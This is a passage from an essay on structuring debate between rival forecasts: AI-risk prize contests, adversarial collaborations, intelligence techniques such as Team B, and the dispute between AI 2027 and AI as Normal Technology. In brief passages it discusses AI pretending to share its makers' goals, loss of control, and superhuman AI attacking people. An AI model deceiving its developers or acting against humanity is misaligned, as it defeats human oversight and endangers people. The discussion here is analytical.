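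This contest pays people to write about an undramatic future, but like "A bright winter," it assumes that the technology stalls, so that future differs from the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Entrants also can't dispute the premise, which the two camps would probably most want to argue about.

### Paying to change the sponsor's mind

In September 2022, the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered much larger sums to people who could change its beliefs about AI. It published three of its probability estimates and said how far an entry would have to move them to win $500,000.

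| Statement | The fund's probability | Move it to |
|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity goes extinct or loses much of its potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% or 35% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% |

An entry that moved either of the top two probabilities below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. The fund also promised at least six smaller prizes for the most informative entries.

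The fund judged the contest itself because it wanted to know whether its own beliefs, which determined how it would spend hundreds of millions of dollars, were wrong. An independent jury could have picked the best essay but couldn't have known whether it had changed the fund's mind. The fund admitted that entrants might doubt whether people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars in this area would acknowledge a mistake. As a check, it planned to have some entries reviewed by superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. If they thought the fund had wrongly denied someone one of the largest prizes, that person would get at least $200,000.

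Many readers doubted that the prize would attract the right people. In the comments on the Future Fund's announcement, Habryka said he started an entry but got stuck because it wasn't clear what the fund's cruxes were. The fund's probabilities showed what it believed, but not which of its reasons it would give up. Linch thought three months was enough only for people who already had a counterargument in mind or written down.

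A commenter called nostalgebraist pointed out that outside experts had already reviewed some of the research behind the fund's views, and that several had disagreed strongly without any visible effect. Tom Davidson, who wrote two of the reports, replied that he had answered each review and that the reviews were more positive than the quoted passages suggested. The commenter also argued that in any contest with judges from one camp, critics whose views are far from the judges' stay away because their entries would take more work and be less likely to succeed.

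A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a mild critic rejects one of the fund's assumptions, has a 30% chance of persuading the judges to drop it, and needs 100 hours to write the entry. With a $500,000 prize, the expected reward is $1,500 an hour. A distant critic rejects three assumptions, has a 30% chance of winning each argument, must win all three, and needs 300 hours. The chance of success is 2.7%, so even with a $1.5 million prize, the expected reward is only $135 an hour. The distant critic would expect to earn more by submitting only the objection the judges are most likely to accept, and the judges would then never see the other two.

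The thresholds also gave entrants who knew good arguments on both sides a reason to leave out one side, because the two would cancel out. One commenter suggested paying for every shift in proportion to its size. Another replied that small shifts are worth much less to a funder than proportional payment implies. A shift a tenth as large redirects about a tenth as much money and improves the use of each redirected dollar by about a tenth as much, so it is worth roughly a hundredth as much.

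FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest closed, so nobody found out how the judging would have worked. Nick Beckstead, whose personal probabilities the fund had used, wrote that it would very probably not pay the prizes. Some entries are still public, and AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* lists several, including Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, started a replacement contest. Schukraft (2022) wrote in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that work published since the fund's announcement would be eligible.

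That contest is the best evidence that a camp can reward strong dissent. Schukraft (2023) reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that it drew 135 submissions and that six shared $225,000. One winner, David Wheaton, argued that AI has less than a 1% chance of only pretending, by default, to share its makers' goals. Schukraft agreed that the winners were more skeptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy. But the winning essays had not changed the judges' views "a ton," and the judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected.

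So the judges did not screen out bold conclusions, though they may have favored entrants who argued in a familiar style. The bigger problem came afterwards, when, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, readers couldn't tell which points the judges had found useful and which they had rejected. He expected most of the effort to go to waste. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the organizers of a forecasting tournament. The tournament was not an entry in the contest, but Schukraft called it the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI.

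### Opponents who write one text

In *Call For Adversarial Collaborations* (2018), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, offered a prize to pairs of opponents who would survey the evidence on a question together. He wasn't sure that people with such disagreements could cooperate at all. Slate Star Codex's *Adversarial Collaboration Contest 2019* (2019) required entrants to write "as a united front" and reach some shared conclusion, even if it was that the evidence couldn't settle the matter. Readers voted for the winner, and Alexander's own vote counted for ten percentage points.

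Slate Star Codex's *2019 Adversarial Collaboration Winners* (2020) reports that 22 of the 30 teams dropped out. The winning essay, on whether eating less slows aging, took 26.9% of the vote, and an essay on the ethics of eating meat took 26.2%. Several readers said the second essay had made them eat less meat. Others wondered whether the evidence had really persuaded the team or the meat-eater just hadn't tried very hard. Alexander said that with unlimited money he would recruit famous opponents whom everyone trusted not to give in.

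The writers changed their views less. After the first contest, Alexander concluded in Slate Star Codex's *Adversarial Collaboration Contest Results* that almost none of them had changed their mind on the main question, but almost all had become a little more moderate. Similarly, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports that academic projects of this kind rarely produce a clear winner.

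Requiring two writers to agree can lead them away from their cruxes. Alexander suspected that two writers on Islam and democracy had drifted to a slightly different topic that they could easily agree on. An essay on colonizing space presented evidence for one side, then switched to the other because of one paragraph on a point it had not mentioned before. Alexander wished the writers had examined that point, if it was their crux.

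The participants' reports were often more revealing than their essays. Two people who wrote about gifted students filled a 150-page document with notes and arguments, and found that they nearly always agreed about what a study showed but disagreed about which studies mattered. One of them advised future pairs to pay close attention when they are bored by a point that excites the other person, because the real disagreement is often there. In the pair on mandatory vaccination, the writer who favored mandates had said beforehand what would make him concede, and he did so when he learned that some countries achieve herd immunity without them.

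### A call for cruxes

A sponsor could combine the better parts of these contests. Suppose the dispute is whether the American economy will grow by more than 10% in any year before 2036. The call for entries might have these terms, each followed by its reason.

1. *Enter as a pair whose probabilities for the main question are at least 40 points apart. Each of you must link to something you wrote on the subject before this call.* The gap rules out mild dissent, and the older text makes it harder to invent an opinion for the money. One of the prizewinners in 2018 admitted to not having had a very formed opinion at the start.

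2. *Submit one question that will have an answer within two years. Give your probabilities for the main question now, after a yes and after a no.* These numbers show whether the question is a crux. Suppose one person is at 60% and the other at 10%. A yes would move them to 70% and 50%, and a no to 25% and 5%. Either answer would shrink the gap from 50 points to 20. For these figures to be consistent, the first person must give a yes a 78% chance and the second an 11% chance, so they also have something to bet on.

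3. *Attach a scenario of up to 1,500 words for each answer. We will not score the writing.* Writing out the details may help a pair find a better question, but scoring the stories would favor the best storytellers.

4. *Do not write a joint conclusion. Each of you may add a page of objections to the other's reasoning.* Pairs who must agree have a reason to choose an easier topic.

5. *A moderator will return any question whose answer is already obvious or that nobody could realistically answer.* The pro-vaccine writer recommended a similar rule, to stop people from promising to concede after a thousand years of clinical trials.

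6. *Five people from each camp will judge. Without seeing your numbers, they will give their own probabilities for the main question after a yes and after a no. The prize goes to the question that they expect to narrow the gap between the camps the most.* A pair could make up numbers that turn any question into a crux, so the prize should depend on other people's. A sponsor who wants to test its own beliefs can take one of the ten seats.

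7. *The first ten pairs with a valid entry get $3,000 each, and the winners get another $10,000. You have six months.* One of the writers on gifted students suggested setting aside 50 to 100 hours, so $1,500 per person comes to between $15 and $30 an hour. A guaranteed payment should reduce the number of pairs who drop out, and it makes the contest less of a gamble for people far from the sponsor's views.

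8. *We will publish every valid entry with the judges' numbers, and ask you and the judges for new probabilities once the question has an answer.* Readers can then see which questions mattered to which camp, and whether people changed their minds as much as they had said they would. The sponsor shouldn't pay them for changing their minds, because some would only pretend to.

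## Appointing an opponent: lessons from competitive intelligence analysis

An author may not find an opponent through an open call. The people who disagree may be busy, distrust the sponsor or think, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that detailed scenarios are the wrong way to argue. The author can then appoint someone to take the other side. Intelligence services have done this for decades, because governments that hide their plans don't correct a rival's mistakes about them. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a guide for analysts, recommends such techniques because analysts work with incomplete and ambiguous information and because the human mind has limits.

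### Four techniques

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, surprising both Israeli and American intelligence. American analysts had seen Syrian units massing near the front and Egyptian forces exercising by the Suez Canal. But *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) quotes documents showing that the analysts thought war unlikely. On the day of the attack, the CIA's daily bulletin called a military adventure "suicidal" for Syria's president. Four techniques might have challenged that conclusion.

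A devil's advocate has the job of arguing against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe it. In 1973, one analyst could have been assigned to make the best possible case that war was coming. The advocate attacks a conclusion and doesn't have to produce a full estimate to replace it.

In a team A/team B exercise, two groups start from different assumptions, write separate assessments of the same evidence, and then challenge each other's conclusions. One team might have assumed that Egypt would not start a war it expected to lose, and the other that it might.

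A red team reasons as the adversary would, to stop analysts from assuming that a foreign leader thinks as they do, a mistake known as mirror-imaging. It need not disagree with anyone. Before the 1973 war, a red team would have put itself in the place of Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and asked what to do next given his aims, army and information. It might have noticed that Sadat could gain from a limited war even without defeating Israel.

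Analysis of competing hypotheses needs no opponent at all. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, lists the evidence, and marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The best explanation is the one with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it. An analyst who had the American reports of early October 1973 might have filled in the matrix like this:

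| Report | Egypt and Syria are about to attack | They fear an Israeli attack | They are holding routine exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian units move to the front, secretly if possible | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| A Syrian officer says his side seriously fears an Israeli attack | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Egyptian forces have been exercising since late September | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
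| Parts of Egypt's air force and navy appear to be training as usual | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The Egyptian exercises fit every explanation, so they don't help us choose between them. The officer's remark seems to favor the defensive explanation, but he might have said the same thing if his superiors had kept an attack plan from him. Two reports count against the routine-exercise explanation and one against each of the others, so the matrix can't distinguish between the attack explanation and the defensive one.

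American analysts still chose between them, largely because they thought war made no sense for Egypt or Syria. If an analyst adds that judgment as a fifth row, the attack hypothesis has two items against it and ranks lower. But the fifth row is an assumption about what Arab leaders wanted, while the other four are observations. The matrix shows how much the analysts' choice depended on that assumption.

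Counting marks also discards information. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Syria would move its units secretly if it planned to attack, and a 30% chance if it only feared an attack. The report should then triple the odds of an attack relative to a defense, but both cells are marked "consistent." An analyst who can estimate such figures should use them instead of the marks.

### The complaint behind Team B

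The best-known exercise of this kind concerned the Soviet Union. Every year, the American intelligence agencies agreed on a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. By the mid-1970s, members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of business executives, retired officers and other prominent citizens, thought the estimates understated the Soviet threat.

They had a reason. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff, describes a series of forecasts that were far too low. In 1964, the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. The estimators had assumed that Soviet leaders would settle for a few hundred missiles as enough to deter an attack, although the United States was building more than 1,000.

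The board's chairman, Admiral George Anderson, proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Gerald Ford in August 1975. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, resisted and persuaded the board to examine the next estimate first. The board found weaknesses in that estimate too, and renewed its proposal in April 1976. By then George Bush, the future president, had replaced Colby, and he agreed to the proposal.

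*The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1978) describes three B Teams. Two studied the technical questions of Soviet air defenses and missile accuracy. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B," studied what the Soviet Union was trying to achieve. Team A was the group of government analysts already writing the intelligence estimate.

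### How the panel was chosen

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the team on Soviet objectives. In *Team B* (1986), he recalls asking officials whether he should judge between competing views or argue for an alternative. They told him that if he disagreed with the official estimate, he should make as strong a case as he could. He chose two members from a CIA list of candidates, who were mostly military officers and defense scientists. He found the others himself, including Paul Nitze, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, and Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency.

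The Senate committee reported that members of the advisory board actively helped choose the panels. Pipes denied collusion and said he had never met a member of the board before he took the job. The dispute matters less than it seems, because the team openly described how it was selected. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B's final report, says the team's members came from analysts known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the official consensus.

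The question was one-sided too. Team B had to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the official estimators believed. No team had to do the same for the view that they were less ambitious. A competent advocate can nearly always make a good case, so finding that one could be made would have revealed little about which view was more likely to be right.

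The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that the team began work on August 18. Its members had at most twelve weeks, which they admitted in the report was too short.

### What Team B concluded

Team B mainly criticized the CIA for mirror-imaging. Most American strategists thought that nobody could win a nuclear war and that the only sensible use of nuclear weapons was therefore to deter one. Team B argued that the official estimators had projected this idea onto Soviet leaders by concentrating on satellite and electronic data and neglecting what Soviet officers wrote.

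The team concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority in every branch of the military, believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and were committed to eventual worldwide dominance. It warned that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983. It also thought economic problems were unlikely to restrain the buildup.

Teams A and B met at CIA headquarters on November 5, 1976. The CIA let young analysts speak first for its side against generals, professors and a former ambassador. According to Pipes, one analyst was so thrown by a question that he sat with his mouth open, unable to speak. The Senate committee later criticized the agencies for allowing the mismatch. Team B's advantage was mainly that its debaters were more experienced, but an audience could easily have concluded that it had better evidence.

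A month later, Pipes heard Team A present a revised estimate that, in his view, agreed with Team B on all essential points. Howard Stoertz, who was responsible for the official estimate, denied this in a letter replying to Pipes's article. He said the agencies had been growing more worried for several years because evidence of a Soviet buildup was mounting. He also said they had accepted some valid points without adopting Team B's views, "some of which were quite extreme." Garthoff also thinks the direct effect on the estimates was small.

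### Leaks and politics

The exercise was supposed to be secret, but *The Boston Globe* described it on October 20, before the team had finished, and *The New York Times* put it on the front page on December 26. President-elect Jimmy Carter had promised to cut the defense budget by $5 billion and pursue a new arms control treaty. Many commentators concluded that Team B was an attempt to stop him, and Henry Kissinger, the outgoing Secretary of State, called it an effort to "sabotage" the treaty.

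The Senate committee could not establish who leaked the story. It found the press accounts garbled and one-sided, and rejected a claim that Team B had reversed the official estimate. Because the report was classified, readers couldn't check any of this. Pipes complained that everyone asked about the team's motives instead of whether its main conclusion was true. The complaint is fair, but only people with security clearances could have properly judged that conclusion.

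The exercise was set up to test an estimate, but it had more influence outside the intelligence agencies, where it became part of the case for a new policy. Nitze helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher defense spending and against the treaty, and Pipes soon joined its executive committee. Ronald Reagan, also a member, gave high posts to nearly thirty of the committee's members within weeks of becoming president in 1981.

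### What the Soviet records showed

Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked the American estimates against Soviet documents, many of them from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defense industry. Accuracy in this table is the distance from the target within which half the warheads would land, so a smaller number means a more accurate missile. The bomber figures are from Garthoff.

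| Subject | American estimate | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first Soviet missiles with independently aimed warheads | 470 meters before Team B, about 400 meters after | 650 to 700 meters |
| Accuracy of the improved missiles of the late 1970s | 220 to 280 meters | 350 to 400 meters |
| Pressure that Soviet missile silos could withstand | 5,000 pounds per square inch or more | 1,500 at most |
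| Backfire bombers in 1984 | 500 (Team B's forecast) | 235 |

The CIA's original estimate already overstated the accuracy of the first of these missiles, and Team B argued for an even higher one. The difference mattered because only very accurate missiles could destroy American missiles in their silos. Podvig calculates that in 1991 Soviet forces had barely reached the ability that American intelligence had credited them with a decade earlier.

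Team B's share of the blame for that error is less certain. Podvig thinks the panel influenced later estimates. Garthoff attributes the overestimates mainly to Soviet missile tests in 1977 and 1978 that seemed to go better than expected. Garthoff was not neutral, since he had criticized alarming accounts of Soviet intentions at the time, but here he defends Team B even though blaming it would have suited his argument.

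A country's intentions are harder to check than its missiles. Podvig finds that the Soviet program concentrated on weapons that could survive an American attack and strike back. Designers hardened missiles against radiation, developed mobile launchers and built an early-warning system. They also worked on much more accurate guided warheads, but that project didn't lead to deployment in those years. Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union had neither a plan nor the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, although he doesn't think its programs were benign.

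Interviews with former Soviet officials support the same conclusion. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that the Soviet high command understood how devastating a nuclear war would be and had accepted the idea of deterrence by the late 1960s. Its commanders made a similar mistake about the United States. They saw from satellite photographs that American silos were close together and poorly protected, and decided that the missiles must be meant for a first strike. Retired officials have reasons to describe their old intentions as defensive, but the spending on survivable weapons supports their account.

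One of Team B's arguments should have worried readers even in 1976. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound. Team B treated this lack of evidence as ominous. Evidence of such a program would have been ominous too, so no finding could have reassured the team. If a lack of evidence is more likely when a program doesn't exist, it has to count at least slightly against the program's existence.

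### The arguments for and against the exercise

Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimates bleaker. He pointed out that the official process already let agencies dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than the CIA did. The Senate committee considered outside review legitimate and some of Team B's criticisms valid, but thought the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome.

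Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that it made sense to choose people who disagreed with the earlier estimates, because the purpose was to find out why those estimates had been misleading. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who doubted the "missile gap," an earlier, mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. He also thought that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it biased.

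Moynihan was right that a panel of critics need not represent every opinion. But such a panel makes the case for one side, and someone still has to weigh that case against the others. At the CIA, Team A had to do this while defending its own past work.

Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the Senate committee had examined only the procedure. He argued that one can't judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. This is a good standard, and Team B did badly by it. Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong.

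Team B's criticism of the CIA's reasoning has held up better than its own conclusions, which shows that a critic can correctly identify a flaw in someone's method and still reach a worse answer. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B identified still affect American assessments of adversaries. Garthoff himself describes American estimators misjudging Soviet forces because they assumed that Moscow shared their priorities. They called the regions around the Soviet Union "peripheral" and couldn't understand why it kept so many medium-range missiles there.

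Even good cooperation didn't guarantee correct estimates. The Senate committee praised the two technical panels for their "mutual give-and-take" with the government analysts and called their contribution constructive. But Soviet records later showed that the correction on missile accuracy, the subject of one of those panels, had gone in the wrong direction.

Team B warned of direct challenges to Western interests, but ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was offering concessions to end the arms race. Neither team had prepared readers for that. Garthoff says a more imaginative "Team C" was needed in 1976. The two teams argued about how aggressively a strong Soviet Union would behave, and an opponent chosen to argue that question was unlikely to ask whether the Soviet Union would stay strong.

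### The devil's advocate as a permanent job

US intelligence officials had considered a milder way to challenge analysts before Team B. After the 1973 war, Colby told Kissinger that analysts needed "an automatic challenge" to their consensus. In January 1974, Graham, who would later join Team B, had a member of his staff act as devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. He thought the idea worth developing, especially for estimates that passed unanimously every year.

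Most of the managers and senior analysts interviewed that November for a proposal were against making it permanent. Some said role-playing pushes advocates to increasingly extreme positions, partly because everyone knows they are playing a role. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a dissent that nobody had grounds to believe. The proposal noted that managers were happiest with the versions least likely to have any effect. Marchio reports that the attempt produced no permanent system but influenced later efforts, including the Red Cell the CIA created after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

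After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence directorate created a small, permanent review department to challenge the work of its other analysts. Israelis know it as *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is likely." Its head could write directly to senior commanders.

The office did not prevent another surprise on October 7, 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza. Israeli news organizations later reported that the office's head had sent written warnings in the preceding weeks, challenging the belief that Hamas was deterred. If the reports are correct, the appointed dissenter did the job, but the people in charge did not act on the warnings. The public record doesn't show how specific the warnings were or how often the office had raised similar alarms before.

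Commanders learn much less from a warning if the office also issues warnings in many quiet months. If its staff have to disagree every time, the fact that they disagree provides no information. Suppose commanders think there is a 2% chance of an attack in a given month, and the office issues a warning before 90% of attacks but also in 45% of quiet months. A warning then raises the chance of an attack only to about 4%. If the office warned in just 5% of quiet months, the same warning would raise it to about 27%.

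### Tests in the laboratory

Psychologists and management researchers have compared some of these techniques in experiments. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, had groups work on a business case in one of three ways. Some groups used a devil's advocate. Others used dialectical inquiry, in which half the group makes a recommendation and the other half builds a rival one from opposite assumptions. The rest tried to reach a consensus.

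Both kinds of conflict led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry surfaced assumptions best. However, the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to keep working together. Dialectical inquiry closely resembles writing paired scenarios, so this is some of the most relevant evidence for them, but it also suggests that opponents may not want to repeat the exercise.

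Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, combined the results of the laboratory studies available by then. Devil's advocacy produced better decisions than an expert's recommendation alone, but dialectical inquiry, which requires a complete alternative, had no clear advantage over the recommendation. A complete alternative also takes more work to produce than a critique, though it may still be worth writing if the aim is to find hidden assumptions.

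An assigned devil's advocate seems to be less useful than a sincere dissenter. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of them. This held even when the group knew that the advocate believed the position, so the assigned role itself seems to weaken an argument. Listeners may treat the argument as part of a procedure and wait for it to end.

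*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 review by Artner, Girven and Bruce from the research organization RAND, cites studies in which devil's advocacy made people more confident in the view they already preferred. People who have heard and dismissed an objection may feel that they have tested their opinion.

The same review found that American intelligence agencies had widely adopted structured techniques after wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but were not systematically checking whether the techniques worked. The few existing tests had mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one of two paired experiments and did little in the other. In a 2004 experiment, analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for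 what one already believes, but only among people without a professional background in intelligence.

Artner and colleagues also examined a small sample of intelligence publications. The minority that used structured techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes. This is some evidence that the techniques help, but analysts may choose them for questions on which they already see several possibilities.

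Later tests of analysis of competing hypotheses have been less encouraging. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 working analysts to use the technique or not. The analysts trained in it did not follow all the steps. Evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

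An earlier experiment by Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), found that analysts who used the technique were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no particular method. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts reduced the average error by 61%. Scenario authors could therefore use a matrix to organize an argument and average several people's estimates to get the probabilities.

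### Choosing an opponent for a scenario

Suppose a group has written a scenario in which AI automates AI research by 2028, and wants a rival account. It should first look for someone who has already publicly disputed that this will happen. If that person doesn't want to write a scenario, the group can pay for a few hours of interviews, have a professional writer draft the account, and let the critic correct it. This is much cheaper than finding a critic who can also write a good story, and the account still presents a view the critic actually holds.

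The wording of an assignment can determine the critic's conclusion in advance. "Can you make a good case that automation will take longer?" does this, as Team B's instructions did. A better assignment is "When do you expect AI to automate AI research, and what happens next?" The critic can then agree with the date and disagree about the consequences. The group should also publish how it chose the critic, who else it considered and who made the decision.

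If the budget allows a second critic, that person should disagree with the first critic as well as with the group. The second critic could be someone who expects automation by 2028 but thinks it will change little outside the laboratory, or someone who thinks a war or a financial crisis will matter more than anything the AI companies do. Adding this critic makes it less likely that all the accounts share an unnoticed assumption, as both teams' accounts did in 1976.

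Both sides need the same evidence, with the same cutoff date. If the group has unpublished data from an AI company, the critic must be able to see it, or the two accounts may differ only because one author knew more. Both sides should have equal time to write and, if they debate in public, speakers of similar experience. Before they start, each side should write down a few observations that would make it less confident in its view, and what it would conclude from finding nothing. Releasing both texts on the same day, with the evidence, would keep either side from describing the other's account before readers can see it.

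A red team is better suited to particular actors than to a whole scenario. For the chapters about China, the group could ask people who have worked in Chinese companies or studied its government to decide what Beijing does, using only what Beijing would know at that point. They may agree with the group about how fast AI is advancing and still choose moves the group didn't expect.

The group should use a devil's advocate only as a last resort. It should give the advocate one important claim to attack, such as that a shortage of chips won't slow automated research, and tell readers that the role was assigned. The authors should then reply in writing, stating which objection they found strongest and whether it changed any of their probabilities. If no probabilities changed, they should explain why, because the result would be the same if they hadn't seriously considered the objections.

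## Comparing two finished accounts: AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Sometimes two rival accounts are already in print, so nobody needs to recruit or appoint an opponent, but someone still has to work out where the accounts differ. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* came out two weeks apart in April 2025, which Narayanan and Kapoor say was a coincidence. By the end of that year, the two groups had debated each other on podcasts, exchanged written replies, met at a workshop and published a joint essay. They agreed about much more than they had expected, but a year later they no longer agreed on some of those points.

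### Replies that missed each other

That summer, the AI Futures Project published *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the main written reply from the *AI 2027* side. In it, Scott Alexander and colleagues dispute six theses: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that people can control AI without aligning it, that speculative risks deserve low priority, and that nobody should prepare for risks that aren't immediate. They consider recursive self-improvement the key disagreement and complain that *AI as Normal Technology* treats it as "something of a sideshow".

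The two sides put a lot of effort into arguing about doctors' use of AI, even though that question isn't a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would spread slowly wherever mistakes can have serious consequences. As evidence, they noted that organizations predicting things like insurance risk or child abuse still mostly use decades-old statistical methods. Alexander's team replied that the boldest users, not the most cautious institutions, determine how fast AI spreads, and cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor answered with an American Medical Association survey that also found that most doctors use AI, but that figure included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

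A better survey could settle what doctors do, but it would probably not change anyone's mind about the larger question. The AI Futures Project bases most of its case on AI use by AI companies, the government and the military. Even if doctors ignored AI completely, the companies could still use it to automate their research. Narayanan and Kapoor think the effects of AI would be slow even if AI research became arbitrarily fast. Each side was putting much of its effort into points that the other could concede without changing its conclusion.

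The two accounts still disagree about whether very fast progress inside a few companies would soon change the world outside them. The invented authors who disagreed about chips and a judge in Ohio ended up with the same question. Alexander's team thinks a company with superintelligence could use it to remove other obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are many obstacles that better AI can't remove.

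The two sides came closer to a measurable disagreement when they discussed why self-driving cars took so long to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety limited how fast developers could expand each round of testing. Alexander's team answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. They think AI takes longer because it learns less from each example, and they see no reason to expect this to last. Researchers can measure how many examples an AI system needs to learn a new task. But a system that learned as efficiently as a teenager would answer only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they also expect societies to restrict experiments on people and organizations, such as drug trials and new economic policies, however much an AI could learn from each one.

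### Disputing one step of the story

The crux is easier to find when a critic accepts most of a scenario. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published *My response to AI 2027* on July 10, 2025. He expects slower progress than the scenario describes, but his main objection is to a later step. If superhuman AI did arrive and attack people, he doubts they would be defenseless, because they would also have better defensive technology by then.

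Defenders of the scenario replied that this technology would come from AI. In the race ending, the best AI systems are all on the same side, so they could fail to produce the defenses or produce poor ones. Buterin's hope therefore seems to require several companies near the frontier, at least one of which has an AI that really is on humanity's side. Kokotajlo reposted the piece as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered it in the comments. According to *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, a reader's account of the exchange, Kokotajlo agreed that a longer timeline would allow more defensive technology and challenged Buterin to write his own version of events. The reader then wrote one inspired by Buterin.

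A few rounds of argument narrowed the dispute about extinction to whether the strongest AI systems would all be on the same side. This happened quickly because Buterin granted the earlier steps for the sake of argument. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the scenario at a much earlier step, so that question is of little use for finding their cruxes.

### A search that failed

Also in July, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop on using AI to automate AI research. Kapoor spent two days there with Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To everyone's surprise, they found none. They disagreed sharply about the long term, but their predictions for the next few years were much the same.

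Such searches may also be hard because people have different mental models of how automation works. *When AI Builds AI*, the organizers' report (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), describes participants talking past each other for this reason. In the "explosion" model, AI does a growing share of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and a 20% boost to productivity becomes tenfold, then a hundredfold. In the "fizzle" model, AI also does more of the work, but the research yields too little to keep the process going. In the "expanding pie" model, people keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't do yet.

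Another model uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about bottlenecks. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s).

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, research goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI does that 80% instantly, research goes only five times as fast, because people still have to do the other 20%.

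Early on, the two accounts can predict nearly the same thing, and people interpret the evidence through whichever one they already believe. When AI systems struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress sees a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress blames the software connecting the AI to the computer, and thinks performance will jump once engineers improve it. When AI automates more research tasks, the person who expects fast progress thinks this will speed up the automation of the rest, while the person who expects slow progress suspects that these were the tasks easiest to specify and check.

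The search could have failed for two reasons. If the two sides expect the same events, they need to look further ahead or find less obvious ones. If they would interpret the same events differently, they need to agree beforehand on what each result would mean.

Toner and colleagues still think better data would help, and they list indicators to collect. One is whether human researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work as AI automates the old kinds, which the expanding pie model predicts. But they warn that evidence about the hardest tasks, such as choosing a research direction, may be scarce until shortly before AI can do everything.

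### Looking for a middle position

After the two texts appeared, many readers tried to find a position halfway between them. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September by warning against mixing the two accounts, which rest on different theories of how technology affects society. They added that the cruxes Alexander had identified were quite different from their own.

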